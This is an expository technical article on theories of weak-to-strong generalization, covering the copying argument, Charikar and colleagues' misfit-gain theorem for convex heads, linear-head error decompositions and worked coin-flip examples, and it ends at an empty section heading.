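# Representation-based and misfit-based theories of weak-to-strong gains

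## The setting: a student trained on a weaker model's labels

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a model whose only training labels come from a less capable model becomes more accurate than that model. The less capable model is the supervisor (papers also use "teacher" or "weak model"), and the model trained on its outputs is the student. The student is normally pretrained, meaning it was trained at length on broad data, such as by predicting the next word of web text, before being adapted to the task.

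The result is odd, because the student is trained only to agree with the supervisor. Two related families of theory try to explain it. Representation-based theories use the features that the student computes for each input to determine which of the supervisor's errors those features can express. Misfit-based theories derive a lower bound on the improvement from the disagreement that remains between student and supervisor at the end of training.

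### The pipeline

Suppose the task is to estimate a person's age from a photograph. Researchers collect $n$ photographs with true ages and fit the supervisor to them. They then run the supervisor on $N$ new photographs and record its estimates, which are the weak labels. The student trains on these $N$ photographs and their weak labels. Finally, the researchers score both models on test photographs with known ages.

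The photographs in the second step must be ones the supervisor was not trained on, because a supervisor can memorize the true labels in its training set and would then pass them on to the student. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) include this requirement in their definition in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The student trains only on the supervisor's predictions for new inputs and has no access to the target function, the label noise or the original labelled set.

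Scoring needs a loss. Most of the theory uses squared loss, which averages the squared difference between two functions over the distribution $P$ of inputs:

$$L(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big].$$

The target $f^*$ is the function that gives the true answer, $f_w$ is the supervisor, and $f_s$ is the student after training. The supervisor's true loss is $L(f_w,f^*)$ and the student's is $L(f_s,f^*)$. The gain is the supervisor's true loss minus the student's, so it is positive when the student has a lower true loss than its supervisor. The misfit, $L(f_s,f_w)$, is the student's remaining loss against the weak labels.

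Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this setting in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were concerned about future AI systems whose work people could no longer judge reliably. As an analogy, they used a small model as the supervisor, in place of the human, and a large model as the student, in place of the future system. Both came from the GPT-4 family of language models. They tested these models on 22 text-classification datasets, chess puzzles, and predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. For the text tasks, they split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half, and used its predicted probabilities on the other half as weak labels. They also trained the large model on true labels to set a ceiling. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, though by very different amounts. On the text tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels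 from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap between its supervisor's performance and the ceiling. On the preference task, students typically recovered closer to a tenth.

### Why copying is the expected outcome

Suppose that training picks the function in some class $F$ with the lowest loss against the weak labels, that $F$ contains the supervisor's function $f_w$, and that there are enough weak labels for this loss to be effectively the average over all inputs. Then $f_w$ has zero loss, which is the lowest possible, and any other function with zero loss agrees with $f_w$ except on a set of inputs with probability zero. The student therefore learns $f_s = f_w$, including the supervisor's errors, and the gain is zero.

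This argument does not depend on the quality of the student. Even a student able to compute the target perfectly would learn the supervisor's errors, because the target has positive loss against labels that contain errors, while $f_w$ has zero loss. Burns and colleagues state the same conclusion for unlimited data. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) write that a powerful enough classifier "should exactly fit the pseudolabeler" (their word for the supervisor) on the inputs the supervisor labels.

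Label noise averages out when the errors are independent of the input and of each other, because the errors on many similar inputs then cancel. But a supervisor's errors are a fixed function of the input. It gives the same wrong age each time it processes the same photograph, and Lang and colleagues point out that no outside noise process corrupts its labels. A student can therefore learn the supervisor's errors as it would any other function.

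Burns and colleagues built artificial cases to see how much this matters. In one, they took the features that a mid-sized model computes for a set of science questions, trained supervisors on only the first few, and gave the student all of them. The student could reproduce its supervisor by ignoring the extra features, and it barely improved on the supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. In another case, they added a sentence to each question that revealed the supervisor's answer, so the student could copy it without any skill. Average recovery fell to 0.2% of the distance to the ceiling, from about 20% on the unaltered tasks.

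These cases are deliberately extreme, but they support the argument. The gain disappears when copying is easy, while the student can do very well when copying is impossible. An ordinary pretrained student must fall somewhere between these extremes, so at least one of the three suppositions must be false for it.

### Representation and head

Whether $F$ contains the supervisor depends on how the student is built. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) split a model into two parts. The representation $h_s$ maps an input to a list of numbers, its features. The head turns those features into an answer. It is usually linear, meaning that it outputs a weighted sum of the features, $f_s(x) = \theta^\top h_s(x)$. The authors attribute the difference between weak and strong models mainly to the representation, since good features let a simple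 head compute the target. They compare a strong model to a speaker of several languages, who can pick up Italian by recombining what they know of Spanish and French.

There are two main ways to train such a model on a new task. Linear probing freezes the representation and fits only a linear head. Full fine-tuning lets all the weights change, including those that compute the features, so the representation also changes. In their main text experiments, Burns and colleagues attached a new two-output linear head and fine-tuned for two passes over the data. They ran linear probes as a separate check.

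With a linear probe, $F$ is the set of weighted sums of known features, so we can say exactly which functions it excludes. With full fine-tuning, $F$ contains every function the large network can be trained to compute, and it's much harder to argue that a small supervisor's function lies outside it. Most of the exact results therefore concern linear probes.

An example from Lang and colleagues shows how much the result can depend on the student's representation. The task is to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The supervisor is a crude rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. One student has a separate feature for every word. Training can give "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative weight and every other word zero, which fits the weak labels perfectly and reproduces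 the rule. The other student is a linear probe on SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that maps sentences of similar meaning to similar features. This probe corrects some of the rule's mistakes and does reasonably well on reviews that contain neither word. Lang and colleagues add that the first student might also avoid copying the rule if its training penalized large weights.

### Regularization, bias and variance

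Such a penalty is a form of regularization, the general name for anything in training that holds a model back from fitting its labels as closely as it could. The standard version for a linear head is ridge regression, which picks the weights that minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\theta^\top h_s(x_i) - f_w(x_i)\big)^2 + \alpha\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives smaller weights and a looser fit. The limit as $\alpha$ goes to zero is called "ridgeless" regression. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, use this formula for the supervisor, the student and the ceiling, and change only the features and labels. Regularization can also be implicit. If there are more features than examples, many different heads fit the labels exactly, and gradient descent (the usual method of training by small corrective steps) tends towards the one with the smallest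 weights even without a penalty. Early stopping, which ends training before the fit is complete, has a similar effect.

A model's error can also be split into bias and variance, which are defined over many hypothetical repetitions of the whole training, each with newly drawn labels. The bias is the squared error of the average prediction over those repetitions, and the variance is the average squared distance of the individual predictions from that average. For example, if the true age is 10 and two equally likely training sets lead to estimates of 9 and 13, the average estimate is 11, so the bias is 1 and the variance is 4. They add up to 5, which is the mean of the squared errors 1 and 9.

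A supervisor's error has two parts. The bias recurs with every training set, because the supervisor's features cannot express the target. The variance comes from noise in the particular $n$ true labels the supervisor was fitted to, and would differ with another set. The distinction makes no difference to the student during training, since it learns from a single supervisor, a fixed function that contains both kinds of error. It does matter for comparing the theories, because Dong and colleagues explain the gain mostly as a reduction in variance, whereas Charikar and colleagues do not separate the two in their argument.

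### Performance gap recovered

Experiments on classification usually report accuracy in place of squared loss, and a raw gain in accuracy is hard to compare across tasks. Burns and colleagues therefore divide it by the gain that true labels would have brought:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}} .$$

The performance gap recovered is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image-recognition network that classified 56.6% of test images correctly. The student was a linear probe on DINO ViT-B/8, a network pretrained on images without labels. It reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9%, the ceiling, when trained on true ones. The performance gap recovered is therefore (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3,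 or 41.5%.

One student can recover a larger share of its gap than another and still be less accurate. A second student in the same experiment, a probe on a different DINO network, reached 60.7% accuracy when trained on the weak labels, against a ceiling of 63.7%. It gained only 4.1 points and was less accurate than the first student, but it recovered more of its gap (57.8%) because its ceiling was lower.

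For regression, Dong and colleagues compute the same ratio from average squared errors, with the signs reversed because lower error is better. They also compare the student with the same strong model trained directly on the $n$ true labels used to train the supervisor. A student can beat its supervisor and still do worse than this model, which needs no weak labels.

### What can stop the copying

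The representation, the head class and the training procedure can each prevent a student from reproducing its supervisor's outputs. All three effects appear in an example small enough to work by hand, with four equally likely inputs whose true values are 2, −2, 2, −2 and a supervisor that outputs 3, −3, 1, −2. The supervisor's squared errors are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so its true loss is 0.75. A student with a separate feature for each input, a linear head and no regularization copies these outputs exactly. The other rows of the table change one thing at a time.

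| What limits the student | Student's outputs | True loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3, −3, 1, −2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Representation: one feature, with values 1, −1, 1, −1 | 2.25, −2.25, 2.25, −2.25 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| Head class: no output larger than 2 in size | 2, −2, 1, −2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Training procedure: ridge penalty with α = 1/16 | 2.4, −2.4, 0.8, −1.6 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

Stopping gradient descent 80% of the way from zero to the weak labels gives the same outputs as the ridge penalty in the last row.

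An obstacle to copying is necessary for a gain but doesn't guarantee one. If the supervisor had output 1, −1, 2, −2, its true loss would have been 0.5, and the student's would have been 0.8, because the same ridge penalty would have shrunk outputs that were already too small. A representation can also hurt the student. If the student in the table had only one feature, with the same value on all four inputs, it could output only a constant, and its loss would be above 4. Every theory therefore needs a second premise, that the obstacle removes mostly error.

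Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, have a compact way to write down this trade-off. For many students the trained function is a fixed linear operation $T$ on the labels, $f_s = T f_w$. If the supervisor's error is $e$, so that $f_w = f^* + e$, then the student's error is

$$f_s - f^* = Te - (f^* - Tf^*).$$

The first term is the part of the supervisor's error that the student reproduces, and the second is the part of the target that it fails to reproduce. With the ridge penalty used in the table, $T$ multiplies everything by 0.8, which removes a fifth of both the supervisor's error and the target.

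The theories differ in how they explain why the student doesn't fully copy the supervisor's mistakes. Charikar and colleagues attribute this to the representation together with the head class. If the heads form a convex set (one that contains every weighted average of its members) and some head computes the target exactly, the gain is at least as large as the misfit. Dong and colleagues look at how much the two models' features overlap. Lang and colleagues rely on the class of functions available to the student and on the student's robustness. A robust student mostly gives similar inputs the same label, so repeating one of the supervisor's mistakes would force it to make further mistakes on neighbouring inputs.

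Other papers focus on how the student is trained. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student's ridge penalty can compensate for too little regularization in the supervisor. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, study ridge penalties in two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse how the student's error in such networks depends on when its training stops.

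Zeinalpour and Najafi observe that explanations of the gain typically give the student some advantage over its supervisor, such as better features, a stronger penalty or an earlier stop. Their first model includes no such advantage, since both sides have the same features and train to completion by the same ridgeless rule. The student can still outperform the supervisor if the number of weak labels is in an intermediate range. It misses the signal if there are too few labels and learns the supervisor's noise if there are too many. The copying argument fails here because its third assumption, unlimited data, does not hold.

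Li and Cai's formula covers linear probes, with or without a ridge penalty, and gradient descent on fixed features, started from zero and stopped at a time set in advance. It does not cover the capped head in the table, whose outputs are not a linear function of the labels, or nonlinear fine-tuning, which Burns and colleagues used for their main results.

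## Misfit and gain under squared loss

The copying argument assumes that the student's class $F$ contains the supervisor's function. Charikar and colleagues assume instead that $F$ contains the target, and keep the argument's other two assumptions, exact training and unlimited weak labels. This lets them prove a lower bound on the gain.

### The theorem

In their Theorem 1, the representation $h_s$ stays frozen and training only chooses a head $g$ from some class $G$. The student's class $F$ is therefore the set of functions $g(h_s(x))$ with $g$ in $G$. The theorem has three premises:

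- Convexity. If two heads are in $G$, so is every weighted average of them. Linear heads qualify, because averaging the outputs of two weighted sums gives the same result as averaging their weights. The individual heads need not be convex functions.
- Realizability. Some head in $G$, applied to the student's features, computes the target $f^*$ exactly.
- Exact minimization. Training returns the function $f_s$ in $F$ with the lowest loss against the supervisor, where the loss is the average over the whole input distribution $P$ and not over a finite sample.

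Under these premises,

$$L(f_s,f^*) \;\le\; L(f_w,f^*) - L(f_s,f_w).$$

The gain is at least the misfit, which can't be negative because it is an average of squares. The student therefore never does worse than its supervisor on average, and it does strictly better whenever the two disagree on more than a negligible set of inputs.

None of the premises concerns the supervisor, so it can have any architecture and features, and its errors can depend on the input in any way.

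### The proof

First, $F$ is convex because the set of heads is convex. The weighted average of two functions $g_1(h_s(x))$ and $g_2(h_s(x))$ in $F$ is $\lambda g_1(h_s(x)) + (1-\lambda)g_2(h_s(x))$. This applies a weighted average of two heads, which is itself a head, to the same features, so it is also in $F$. The representation can be arbitrarily nonlinear because the averaging happens after it. However, both functions must share one representation, so this step doesn't apply to a student whose features change in training.

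Second, the student is the projection of the supervisor onto $F$, meaning the member of $F$ closest to $f_w$ under squared loss. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, build on this geometric view to extend the theorem to other losses. They note that a closest member exists and is unique if the convex set is also closed, meaning it contains the limits of its convergent sequences. They also show that, for any tolerance $\epsilon$, a student whose misfit is close enough to the minimum satisfies the inequality up to $\epsilon$.

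Third, expand the supervisor's true loss. Writing $f_w - f^*$ as $(f_w - f_s) + (f_s - f^*)$ and squaring gives

$$L(f_w,f^*) = L(f_s,f_w) + L(f_s,f^*) + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f_w-f_s)(f_s-f^*)\big].$$

The theorem follows if the last term, the cross term, is zero or positive. To show this, consider the functions on the straight path from the student to the target, $f_t = f_s + t(f^* - f_s)$ for $t$ between 0 and 1. The target is in $F$ by realizability, so every point on the path is in $F$ by convexity. None of them can be closer to the supervisor than $f_s$ is, since $f_s$ is the closest member of $F$. Expanding $L(f_t,f_w) \ge L(f_s,f_w)$ gives

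$$2t\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f_w-f_s)(f_s-f^*)\big] + t^2 L(f_s,f^*) \;\ge\; 0.$$

Dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ shrink to zero removes the second term and leaves the cross term, which must therefore be at least zero. This means the supervisor, the student and the target form a triangle whose angle at the student is at least 90 degrees, so the square of the side opposite that angle is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides.

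A one-input example shows why the gain can exceed the misfit. Suppose the true value is 1, the student can output any number up to 2, and the supervisor outputs 3. The student outputs 2, so the misfit is 1. The true loss falls from 4 to 1, a gain of 3.

Without convexity, the result can fail. Suppose the true value is 0 and the student can output only 0 or 3. If the supervisor outputs 2, the student outputs 3, because 3 is closer to 2 than 0 is. The misfit is again 1, but the true loss rises from 4 for the supervisor to 9 for the student.

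Regularization also violates the theorem's assumptions. In the earlier example where a ridge penalty shrank outputs that were already too small, the misfit was 0.1, but the gain was −0.3. The penalized student doesn't exactly minimize the loss over all linear heads. It does so over the convex class of linear heads whose weight norm is within a certain limit, but the target's weights exceed that limit, so realizability fails for that class.

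### Linear heads: inherited and excluded error

For a linear head with no penalty, the inequality becomes an equality because a linear class contains the entire line through $f_s$ and $f^*$, including the points on the far side of the student from the target. The path argument therefore also works for negative $t$, where dividing by $t$ reverses the inequality. The cross term is then both at least and at most zero, so it is zero. This means that the angle at the student is 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit.

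The equality has a simple interpretation in terms of the supervisor's error $e = f_w - f^*$. Call two functions orthogonal if their product averages to zero over the inputs. Any error splits uniquely into a part $e_{\text{in}}$ that belongs to $F$ and a part $e_{\text{out}}$ that is orthogonal to everything in $F$. The supervisor's function is then $f^* + e_{\text{in}} + e_{\text{out}}$. The closest member of $F$ is $f^* + e_{\text{in}}$, so

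$$f_s - f^* = e_{\text{in}}, \qquad f_w - f_s = e_{\text{out}}, \qquad L(f_w,f^*) = \mathbb{E}[e_{\text{in}}^2] + \mathbb{E}[e_{\text{out}}^2].$$

The student inherits $e_{\text{in}}$ in full and excludes $e_{\text{out}}$ in full. Both the misfit and the gain equal the average of $e_{\text{out}}^2$.

Li and Cai obtain the same identity as a special case of their formula for linear learners. With an exact linear fit and a realizable target, the student reproduces the whole target, and only $e_{\text{in}}$ remains. They also prove that only when the learner is an orthogonal projection is the error the student reproduces orthogonal to the part of the target it misses, for every target and supervisor. A learner with a ridge penalty is not an orthogonal projection, so the two parts can reinforce each other or partly cancel, as when the penalty shrinks outputs that the supervisor had made too large.

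### An example with three features

Suppose each input consists of three independent fair coin flips $x_1, x_2, x_3$, each recorded as 1 or −1. The flips are orthogonal and each has an average square of 1, so the squared loss between two weighted sums of them is the sum of the squared differences in their weights. Let the target be $2x_1 + x_2$, or (2, 1, 0) for short, and let the supervisor be (1.6, 1.3, 0.8). The student's only features are $x_1$ and $x_2$.

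The supervisor's error is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.8), so its true loss is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.64 = 0.89. A student with weights $a$ and $b$ has a loss of $(a-1.6)^2 + (b-1.3)^2 + 0.64$ against the weak labels. Training minimizes this loss at (1.6, 1.3, 0), leaving a misfit of 0.64. The student's true loss is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, so the gain is 0.89 − 0.25 = 0.64, which equals the misfit.

For example, when the first two flips are both 1, the target is 3 whatever the third flip is. The supervisor outputs 3.7 if the third flip is 1 and 2.1 if it is −1. The student's features are the same in both cases, so it must output the same value for both. The best fit is the average of the two labels, 2.9, which removes the supervisor's dependence on $x_3$.

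The gain is also an average, so the student may do worse than the supervisor on particular inputs. When the flips are 1, −1 and 1, the target is 1, the supervisor outputs 1.1 and the student outputs 0.3. Here the supervisor's mistake on $x_3$ happens to offset its mistakes on the other two features.

Two more supervisors show what happens when all of the error lies inside the student's class.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's true loss | Student | Student's true loss | Misfit | Gain |
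|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.6, 1.3, 0.8) | 0.89 | (1.6, 1.3, 0) | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| (1.6, 1.3, 0) | 0.25 | (1.6, 1.3, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| (2.5, 1.8, 0) | 0.89 | (2.5, 1.8, 0) | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third supervisors use only features that the student has, so the student copies them exactly. The third supervisor is as inaccurate as the first, but its student is much worse than the first's. More generally, Li and Cai prove that if the target is realizable and we know only a supervisor's true loss, the gain can be anything from zero up to that loss.

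The first two rows also show that a large gain doesn't imply a good student. The two supervisors produce the same student, and the first shows a gain only because it is less accurate than the second. If its third weight were 10, the gain would be 100 and the student's true loss would still be 0.25. Increasing the misfit in this way doesn't make the student more accurate, although Charikar and colleagues suggest looking for supervisors that have a large misfit with the student.

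Charikar and colleagues also say that under realizability any misfit is "in the correct direction", because projection moves the supervisor's function only towards the target. This is true, but the proof works for any member of $F$, not just the correct answer $f^*$. In the example, the student is closer than its supervisor to (2, 1, 0) by 0.64, and closer to (−2, 5, 0) by the same amount. The student gains because the target is in $F$ and the supervisor is not. Training provides no further information about where in $F$ the target is.

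### Synthetic experiments

Charikar and colleagues first tested the relation on artificial data, where they could control the representations. The true representation was a randomly initialized five-layer neural network that mapped 8 input numbers to 16 features. Each task was a random linear function of those features. The inputs were drawn from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 500.

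To build the two models' representations, they trained a two-layer network for the supervisor and an eight-layer network for the student on 10 tasks, with 2,000 examples of each. They then froze both networks and drew 100 new tasks. For each new task, they fitted a linear head on the supervisor's features to 2,000 true labels, used the fitted supervisor to label 2,000 fresh inputs, and fitted a linear head on the student's features to those weak labels. They estimated both models' true losses and the misfit on another fresh sample, then plotted gain against misfit with one point per task.

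The experiment had three versions. In the first, the student had the true representation, so realizability held exactly. In the second, the student's and supervisor's representations both came from the training on 10 tasks. In the third, both came from adding random noise to every weight of the true network, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for the student and 0.05 for the supervisor. In all three, the gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit.

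In the version with the true representation, equality is a mathematical consequence of using linear heads, and only finite samples or incomplete training could disturb it. The other two versions are more informative. For a linear student that minimizes the loss exactly, Li and Cai's identities give

$$\text{gain} = \text{misfit} - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f^*(f_w - f_s)\big].$$

The last term is zero if the target is in $F$, because $f_w - f_s$ is orthogonal to everything in $F$. Points close to the line where gain equals misfit therefore suggest that the target was nearly realizable, even though the student had only an approximation of the true features. Near-realizability was easier here than it would be in practice, because the eight-layer network had trained on tasks built from the same 16 features as the test tasks. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two networks, the misfit measured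 a loss in accuracy instead of a gain.

They also repeated the version with two trained representations using heads that the theorem doesn't cover, which passed the weighted sum through a standard nonlinear function: tanh, sigmoid, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The classes of functions these heads can produce aren't convex. For example, the average of $\text{ReLU}(z)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-z)$ is $|z|/2$, which no single ReLU of a linear function can produce. The gain still followed the misfit for all three. This is encouraging, but it comes from one artificial setup, and the student that could output only 0 or 3 shows that the relation doesn't hold for every non-convex class.

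### Experiments on molecules and text

In their experiments on real data, Charikar and colleagues predicted the properties of molecules. The student's representation was MolBERT, a 12-layer transformer with 768 features that its developers had pretrained for 100 passes over a large set of molecules. The supervisors were transformers with two layers and between 8 and 96 features, pretrained for two passes. All of them had linear heads on frozen features. The three datasets were ESOL (solubility in water), FreeSolv (the energy released or absorbed when a molecule dissolves in water) and Lipop (how readily a molecule dissolves in fats), each with three splits into training and test data.

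Charikar and colleagues conclude from their plots that the misfit accurately characterizes the gain here too. The averages they report for each supervisor support this conclusion less well. Theorem 1 limits the student's error to at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit, and they list this limit next to the student's measured error. The table below gives the supervisors with the smallest and largest discrepancy in each dataset.

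| Dataset | Supervisor's number of features | Supervisor's error minus misfit | Student's measured error | Misfit minus gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 12 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 0.04 |
| Lipop | 96 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 0.17 |
| ESOL | 24 | 0.49 | 1.63 | 1.14 |
| ESOL | 12 | 0.01 | 3.44 | 3.43 |
| FreeSolv | 24 | 6.50 | 6.59 | 0.09 |
| FreeSolv | 12 | 2.98 | 9.51 | 6.53 |

The student's error exceeded the limit for all eight supervisors on all three datasets. The excess was small on Lipop but often larger than the limit on ESOL and FreeSolv, although the FreeSolv figures varied widely between splits. For four supervisors on ESOL and one on FreeSolv, the misfit was larger than the supervisor's error, which made the limit negative. A squared error cannot be negative, so at least one premise must have failed. Charikar and colleagues take the negative values as a sign that the error terms in their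 second theorem, which allows for finite data and an imperfect representation, were not negligible.

The three-feature example shows how a finite sample can do this. Suppose the student trains on too few weak labels and ends up at (1.0, 1.3, 0) instead of (1.6, 1.3, 0). The misfit rises from 0.64 to 1.00, which is more than the supervisor's loss of 0.89. The upper limit on the student's loss would then be −0.11, but the actual loss is 1.09. The extra 0.36 of misfit comes from a fitting error, which makes the student worse here. Measured misfit includes both this kind of disagreement and the kind that produces a gain, and the share of each can't be determined from the total.

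The two text experiments followed the same procedure. One used essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. Graders had scored the essays from 1 to 5 on six criteria, such as grammar and vocabulary, and Charikar and colleagues treated each criterion as a separate task. The student was a linear probe on BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, and the supervisors were probes on smaller versions of BERT with two to eight layers. The other experiment predicted scores from 0 to 4 for French reviews of public services. The student was a French language model with 335 million parameters, and the supervisors were eight smaller French models. The plots of gain against misfit largely followed the same trend as before.

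All of these experiments used frozen representations, and the largest student was far smaller than the models Burns and colleagues trained. The results support the relation between misfit and gain for linear probes with enough data. Charikar and colleagues say that regression experiments on a much larger scale are still needed.

### How large the misfit will be

Anyone who has trained a student can compute its misfit without true labels, and under the three premises this gives a lower bound on the student's gain. The theorem doesn't predict the misfit before training, though, and its premises allow a misfit of zero.

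The misfit's two roles also appear to conflict. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that the student's improvement can't exceed a constant times the square root of its disagreement with the supervisor. They prove this for classification and extend it to regression. A large improvement therefore requires a large disagreement, but the student is trained to minimize that disagreement. Yao and colleagues call this a paradox and conclude that the training objective probably limits the improvement.

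For a convex class that contains the target, the conflict is less severe than it looks. Training removes the disagreement that the student can remove, and the rest is the distance from the supervisor to $F$. In the three-feature example, training can reduce the misfit to 0.64 but no further, and the gain equals this remaining misfit. Stopping early would leave a larger misfit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the extra disagreement would help.

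Adding features to the student can shrink this remainder but never increase it. If the student in the example also had $x_3$, it could reproduce the first supervisor exactly. The misfit and the gain would both be zero, and the student's true loss would rise from 0.25 to 0.89, even though its old features were already enough to compute the target. Burns and colleagues saw a similar result in an artificial case where the student had all of its supervisor's features and barely improved on the supervisor. On this account, a student does best with a representation that can express the target but few of the supervisor's errors, and a larger model doesn't automatically have one.

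Whether a pretrained model has such a representation also depends on the supervisor, whose features determine what kinds of errors it makes. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) criticizes the theorem for assuming that the student's representation is good while leaving the supervisor's unspecified. The paper argues that this leaves the exact conditions for a gain unclear.

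## When the student cannot represent the target

Realizability is a demanding premise because, for a linear head, it requires some weighted sum of the student's features to equal the target on every input. It fails in the three-feature example if the target becomes (2, 1, 0.5) while the supervisor stays at (1.6, 1.3, 0.8) and the student's features remain $x_1$ and $x_2$. The true answer then depends a little on the third flip, which the student's features don't include.

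The supervisor's error is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.3), so its true loss is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.34. The weak labels and the student's features have not changed, so the student again ends up at (1.6, 1.3, 0), with a misfit of 0.64. Its error against the new target is (−0.4, 0.3, −0.5), which gives a true loss of 0.50. The gain is 0.34 − 0.50 = −0.16, compared with 0.64 for the old target.

The student drops the part of the supervisor's function that depends on $x_3$. That part was all error under the old target, but the new target gives $x_3$ a weight of 0.5. The supervisor's weight is 0.8, so dropping it increases the error in that weight from 0.3 to 0.5.

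### The exact gain for a linear head

For a linear head with no penalty, we can work out the gain exactly. Split the target in the same way as the supervisor's error, into a part $f^*_{\text{in}}$ that belongs to the student's class $F$ and a part $f^*_{\text{out}}$ that is orthogonal to everything in $F$. The supervisor's function is then

$$f_w = (f^*_{\text{in}} + e_{\text{in}}) + (f^*_{\text{out}} + e_{\text{out}}).$$

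The student keeps the first bracket and drops the second, so its error is $f_s - f^* = e_{\text{in}} - f^*_{\text{out}}$. These two parts are orthogonal, and so are the two parts of the supervisor's error, which gives

$$L(f_s,f^*) = \mathbb{E}[e_{\text{in}}^2] + \mathbb{E}[(f^*_{\text{out}})^2], \qquad L(f_w,f^*) = \mathbb{E}[e_{\text{in}}^2] + \mathbb{E}[e_{\text{out}}^2].$$

Subtracting one from the other yields the identity that Li and Cai prove for this kind of student:

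$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}[e_{\text{out}}^2] - \mathbb{E}[(f^*_{\text{out}})^2].$$

The gain is the supervisor's squared error outside the student's space minus the target's squared size there. In the example, this is 0.09 − 0.25 = −0.16.

The subtracted term is also the ceiling's loss, which is the loss the student would have after training on unlimited true labels. A student therefore improves on its supervisor only if the error it excludes is larger than this loss, a stricter condition than having a ceiling better than the supervisor. In the example, the ceiling's loss is 0.25 and the supervisor's is 0.34, so the student has the better features by the usual test. Trained on weak labels, it still does worse than its supervisor, and the performance gap recovered is −0.16 / 0.09, or about −178%.

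The misfit no longer indicates any of this, because it is the average square of the whole second bracket, $f^*_{\text{out}} + e_{\text{out}}$, which mixes correct information with error. The table below varies only the supervisor's weight on $x_3$. The student has weights (1.6, 1.3, 0) and a true loss of 0.50 in every row.

| Supervisor's weight on $x_3$ (correct value 0.5) | Supervisor's true loss | Misfit | Gain |
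|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 1.94 | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.04 | −0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.64 | −0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |

Weights of −0.8 and 0.8 produce the same misfit, but one gives a large gain and the other a loss. The misfit understates the gain when the components of the supervisor and the target outside the student's space point in opposite directions, and overstates it when they point in the same direction. They usually point in the same direction if the supervisor has learned anything useful outside that space.

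Li and Cai use a similar construction to prove that unlabelled data can't determine the sign of the gain. The student again receives only the first two of three coin flips, and one of its supervisors is (2, 1, 1). The target is either (0.5, 0, 1) or (−0.5, 0, −1). The student is (2, 1, 0) and the misfit is 1 in both cases, but the gain is −1 for the first target and 3 for the second. Without true labels, the two cases can't be told apart, even with unlimited inputs and every output of both models, so any rule for guessing the sign of the gain must be wrong at least half the time for one of the two targets. The missing quantity is the average product of the target and the disagreement, $\mathbb{E}[f^*(f_w - f_s)]$, which is zero under realizability and otherwise can't be estimated without true labels.

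### When the supervisor lacks a feature

Error also arises in the opposite case, where the student can represent part of the target that the supervisor can't. In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a supervisor that has found the best fit to the target on its own features. They prove that a student with unlimited labels from this supervisor reaches the best fit its own features allow only if the part of the target that the supervisor misses has no component in the student's space. The student inherits any such component as error. Xue and colleagues likewise trace the mistakes a student learns to what the student can learn but its supervisor can't.

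For example, suppose the target is still (2, 1, 0.5) and the supervisor has only $x_2$ and $x_3$. With unlimited true labels, the supervisor learns (0, 1, 0.5), and its true loss is 4. The student has $x_1$ and could give it the correct weight of 2, but the weak labels don't depend on $x_1$. The student therefore learns (0, 1, 0), with a loss of 4.25 compared with its ceiling of 0.25.

This supervisor's weight on each flip is either correct or zero, so its error outside the student's space is never larger than the target itself, and the identity rules out a positive gain. A supervisor can produce a gain only if it outputs something false that the student can't represent. Noise in its training labels can cause this, and so can features that combine inputs the student can represent with inputs it can't. If the supervisor's features were $x_2$ and the sum $x_1 + x_3$, its best fit would be (1.25,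 1, 1.25), because it must give $x_1$ and $x_3$ the same weight. The student would learn (1.25, 1, 0), and its loss would be 0.8125, compared with the supervisor's 1.125.

### Charikar and colleagues' second theorem

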